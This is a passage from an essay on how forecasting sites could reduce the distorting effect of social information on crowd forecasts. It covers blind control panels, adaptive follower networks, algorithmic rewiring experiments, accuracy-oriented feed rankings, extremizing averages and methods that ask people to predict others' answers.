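After the hidden period ends, nobody knows what the crowd would have thought without the display. A site could find out by randomly picking a few users for each question and never showing them any social information about it. No forecasting site appears to keep such a panel permanently, although Estimize's blind users served as one during the 2015 experiment.

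A panel can be small. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1 and each person's error has variance s², the mean of 50 private forecasts has an error variance of 0.118s², compared with 0.101s² for 1,000 forecasts. When a typical person is off by 20 percentage points, using the smaller panel adds only 0.0007 to the expected Brier score. The panel's mean could therefore replace the public forecast if the display went badly wrong.

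The panel also measures how far the display moves people. Suppose the panel averages 60%, and the other 950 users, who have seen a figure of 80%, average 66%. The display has pulled them about 6 of the 20 points, or 30% of the way. The site can then estimate what a user thought privately:

private forecast = (reported forecast − 0.3 × displayed figure) / 0.7.

One question gives only a rough estimate of the pull, since the two averages would typically differ by about 3 points through chance alone.

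Learning which group is more accurate takes much longer. Suppose the panel is exactly right on a series of toss-ups and the other users are 5 points off. The site would need about 1,600 resolved questions to show the difference clearly. If the others were 20 points off, it would need about 100. A curator that harms forecasts slightly could therefore go undetected for years, even on a site that runs the right test.

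Panel members forecast without the crowd's help. If the site draws a new panel for each question, a user loses that help on one question in 20, and the site can rank panel members against each other so that nobody drops down the leaderboard because of serving on a panel. The site can't stop panel members from looking up the price on Polymarket. Companies that already test rankings on random groups of users could run a panel cheaply, but they have a reason not to, because the results might show that their own ranking makes forecasts worse.

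### Letting people choose whom to follow

Social information can help a crowd if people learn whose answers to trust. *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with 1,421 people recruited online. Participants worked in groups of 12 and guessed the correlations in 20 scatter plots, one at a time. Some people got clear plots and others got sparse or misleading ones, but nobody knew whose were better. The quality of each person's plots stayed the same for ten rounds, and then the researchers reshuffled who got which quality.

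Everyone guessed alone first. In the connected groups, people then saw the answers of up to three others and revised their own. Some of these groups had fixed connections, while others let people choose whom to follow after each round. The second experiment also varied whether people saw no scores, only their own, or everyone's. The table shows how much each change reduced error. The "settled" rounds are 6 to 10 and 16 to 20, when people had had time to learn who was reliable.

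| Change | Individual error, all rounds | Group error, all rounds | Individual error, settled rounds | Group error, settled rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to follow, instead of fixed neighbors | 17% | 18% | 36% | 40% |
| Seeing one's own score, instead of no scores | 7%* | 11%* | 21% | 29% |
| Seeing everyone's scores, instead of only one's own | 20% | 16% | 32% | 29% |

The two results with an asterisk are not statistically significant. In the settled rounds, when people could choose whom to follow, the full group's average answer had a 16% lower error than the best member of a group whose members worked alone. People's first guesses were no better in the connected groups, so the gain came from how they combined their answers.

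Accurate people attracted more followers mainly when scores were public. The correlation between a person's accuracy and their number of followers was 0.62 when everyone's scores were visible, 0.3 when people saw only their own score and 0.2 when they saw none. On Estimize, popular users were no more accurate than others.

Relying on too few people still reduces accuracy. Almaatouq and colleagues averaged only the best-scoring members of each group, and dropping the weakest members improved the estimate until about four were left. With fewer than four, the errors became more variable and eventually larger. A site could use this result without connecting its forecasters in a network, by averaging the private forecasts of the better ones.

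Forecasting is a harder setting for this method. Participants learned their scores within seconds, and anyone given clear plots kept getting them for ten rounds. Forecasters may wait months for a score that depends heavily on luck. In the researchers' simulations, the advantage of adaptive networks shrank as scores became noisier, until the networks did no better than people working alone.

A company paid by engagement has good reason to offer a follow button, which encourages people to return, but less reason to publish everyone's accuracy, since many users would learn they are below average. The experiment suggests that a follow button without accuracy scores would lose much of the benefit.

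### Algorithms that rewire a forecasting crowd

A curator can also choose whose forecasts each person sees. Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision-making in online social networks*, designed three rules for doing this without knowing the right answer, in groups of 16:

- The mean-extreme rule corrects outliers. If the group's average is below 50%, it shows the lowest forecast to the three people with the highest ones, and if the average is above 50%, it does the reverse.
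- The polarize rule protects disagreement. It stops the highest and lowest forecasters from seeing anyone else and shows each of them to two people near the middle.
- The scheduling rule pairs people up so that nobody meets the same person twice.

In most of their simulations, the first and third rules helped and the second hurt. The researchers then tested the rules on 704 people in 44 groups, who in January 2021 forecast ten real events, such as whether Bitcoin would be worth less than $30,000 on February 8. Each person gave a private forecast and a reason for it, then read other people's forecasts and reasons and revised four times. People in the control groups kept the same neighbors throughout.

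Burton and colleagues found no effect in their planned comparison. After discussion, control groups had an average Brier score of 0.27, and the groups under the three rules scored between about 0.25 and 0.28, differences that chance can easily explain. In an unplanned analysis, they compared each group's forecast before and after discussion. Discussion raised the error by about 0.02 in the control groups and lowered it by about 0.01 under the polarize rule. The difference was just significant (p = 0.044), but it disappeared when they measured error as the plain distance from the outcome instead of its square, so I would treat it as a hint at most.

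The participants also knew little about the events. Their groups ended on the right side of 50% in 228 of 440 cases, so any rule had little evidence to spread.

Burton and colleagues think the best rule depends on how the first forecasts are distributed. They simulated the rules again with real first estimates from 54 tasks in earlier experiments. The mean-extreme rule did best on 31 tasks, mostly those with very skewed estimates. The polarize rule did best on 15, where there was little skew, and the scheduling rule on the other 8. But averaged over all tasks, the three rules and the fixed network had almost the same error, 0.016 or 0.017, so a site that used one rule everywhere would gain almost nothing. To do better, it would have to choose a rule for each question based on the private forecasts, which nobody has tested on people.

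The rules did not significantly change how accurate individuals were. Participants were paid for a session of about an hour, so there is no evidence on whether they would return to a site that used these rules. An engagement-driven company has no obvious reason to test this.

### Feeds chosen for accuracy

Real curators choose posts and comments as well as numbers. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) compared engagement ranking with a ranking meant to improve forecasts. First, 497 Americans voted on 12 short posts about each of six topics. They upvoted 57% of the posts that agreed with their own view and 24% of those that disagreed with it.

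Then 995 other people stated a belief on each topic, read three of the 12 posts and stated their belief again. Three of the topics were forecasts: whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, whether the S&P 500 share index would fall between January and July, and whether President Biden's approval rating would be above 44%. Only the first event happened.

Each person saw posts from one of five rankings. The one designed for accuracy, called intelligence-based ranking, showed people posts that the other political side had upvoted and their own side had passed over. The researchers compared rankings by drawing groups of 100 people from each and calculating how often one ranking's group improved more than another's.

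| Accuracy-seeking ranking compared with | Crowd's forecast improved more | Individuals' forecasts improved more |
|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 67% | 80% |
| Posts with the most upvotes from the user's own side | 60% | 72% |
| Posts with the most even support from both sides | 57% | 59% |
| Posts with the most votes of any kind | 17% | 25% |

Surprisingly, the simplest kind of engagement ranking, which counts all votes, up or down, beat the ranking designed for accuracy (last row). Readers found its posts less civil and more emotional than those in any other feed. The feed of posts that the user's own side liked, which is closest to what social media companies do, was the least accurate of the five. It was also the most popular, and people rated its posts the most insightful.

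The experiment therefore suggests that personalization did more harm than vote counting did. The evidence is weak, because the experiment covered only three events, with about 200 people per ranking. Drawing thousands of groups from the same 200 people adds no new events. A ranking could look accurate just because its posts happened to argue for what came true.

The drawback for a company is clearer, since the feed people liked best misled them most. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), Philipp Lorenz-Spreen says a better algorithm has little value if users just leave. Burton and his colleagues think political regulation may be necessary, according to the University of Copenhagen.

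Forecasting sites could also assess the explanations that users often give for their forecasts. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model check 55,463 explanations from a forecasting tournament for 60 patterns, such as the use of past frequencies or oversimplification, and combined the results into one score. On a subset that people had also rated, this score had a correlation of 0.23 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.07 for the human ratings. People gave higher ratings to longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

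A site that ranks comments by likes may therefore be promoting long ones. Metaculus chooses its top comments of the week by upvotes, by votes from readers who changed their minds and, to a lesser extent, by ratings of the key factors a comment lists. These all measure whether a comment persuades people. Adding the model's score to the ranking would probably reduce engagement only slightly, but 0.23 is a weak correlation, and the score is better at spotting poor forecasters than at finding the best ones. Commenters could also learn to write in a style that scores well, especially with an AI's help.

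### Pushing the average away from 50%

The remaining measures change only how a site combines forecasts. Averages are often too cautious when people have different evidence. Suppose five people start at even odds, and each finds independent evidence that justifies a forecast of 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together they justify odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%, but the average forecast is only 70%.

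A site can correct for this by pushing the average away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. The usual formula is

adjusted odds = (odds of the average)^α,

where α is a number above 1. In the example the right α is 5. If all five people had read the same article, it would be 1, and the average would already be correct. An α of 2.5 turns 70% into 89%. That lowers the expected Brier score by 0.037 if 89% is right, and raises it by the same amount if 70% is right.

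Extremizing can reduce accuracy when people have seen the crowd's forecast, because their forecasts already include some of one another's evidence. The available figures fit this. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, where nobody saw other people's forecasts, an aggregate that gave active people more weight and moved the result closer to 0 or 1 was much more accurate than the simple mean. On Metaculus, where people can see the median, a model that weighted and recalibrated users scored 0.107 on questions that resolved in 2021, against 0.108 for the ordinary crowd forecast. Metaculus retired the model in November 2024. The two crowds also differ in many other ways.

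The formula also assumes that people started at 50%. Suppose a type of event happens 5% of the time, and three forecasters each find independent evidence that raises their forecast from 5% to 20%. Together, their evidence justifies a forecast of 85%. With α = 2, the formula lowers the average from 20% to 6%, when it should raise it.

A curator that adds more questions about rare events, or starts showing the crowd's forecast earlier, will therefore make last year's α wrong. Otherwise the method places no burden on users, though they may be puzzled to see a headline figure of 89% above a list of individual forecasts of 70%. A company that earns money from engagement has no reason to object to the method.

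### Asking what other people will say

A site can estimate how much evidence people share by also asking them to predict everyone else's answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. The standard example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 60% say yes, but people predict on average that 80% will. "No" then gets 40% when people expected 20%, so the method chooses "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. The method works here because people who know the capital also know that many others will get it wrong, while people who don't know it have no reason to expect disagreement.

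The method needs no record of who was right before, so it works on new questions. However, it picks an answer without giving a probability, and it relies on a better-informed group, which may not exist for many forecast questions.

In 2019, Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a related method for numerical forecasts, called pivoting. Suppose people forecast how many seats a party will win. Everyone has seen a poll that points to 100. Each person also has private evidence, which averages 140 across the crowd, the correct number. If people give the poll and their private evidence equal weight, the average forecast is 120.

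Now the site asks them to predict the average forecast. Each person knows that the others have seen the poll, and their best guess about the others' private evidence is their own forecast. Someone who forecasts 120 therefore predicts (100 + 120)/2 = 110, and so does the crowd on average. The gap between 120 and 110 reveals the pull of the shared poll, and the site can undo it:

corrected forecast = average forecast + (average forecast − average prediction of others) / k,

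where k is the weight people give their private evidence. The site can estimate k from the answers, since someone whose forecast is 20 seats higher predicts an average that is 10 seats higher, which gives k = 0.5. The corrected forecast is 120 + 10/0.5 = 140. If the site doesn't trust its estimate of k, it can set k to 1, which gives a cautious 130.

This works only if people understand what information they have in common. If the 140 came from one AI model that all of them had consulted, each believing that the others had not, the same calculation would return the AI's 140, whether it was right or wrong. The site also has to ask people before it shows them the crowd's forecast, since afterward everyone would just repeat it.

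The second question roughly doubles the work of forecasting, which will reduce participation somewhat. But the site can tell people how well they predicted the crowd as soon as the hidden period ends, instead of months later. An engagement-driven company might like this quick feedback, although rewarding accurate predictions of the crowd too heavily would train people to study the crowd instead of the event.

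If a site knows exactly what each forecaster can and can't see, it may be able to combine their forecasts without asking them for anything else. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely situations, A, B and C. One well-calibrated forecaster can't tell A from B, and says 30% in both and 70% in C. Another can't tell B from C, and says 10% in A and 60% in both of the others. The 30% must be the average of A and B, so if A is 10%, B must be 50%. The site can therefore forecast 10% in A, 50% in B and 70% in C, which is better than either forecaster can do alone. A curator has some of the information this requires, because a company paid by engagement already logs the articles, comments and averages it shows each user in order to predict clicks. It doesn't know what users read elsewhere.
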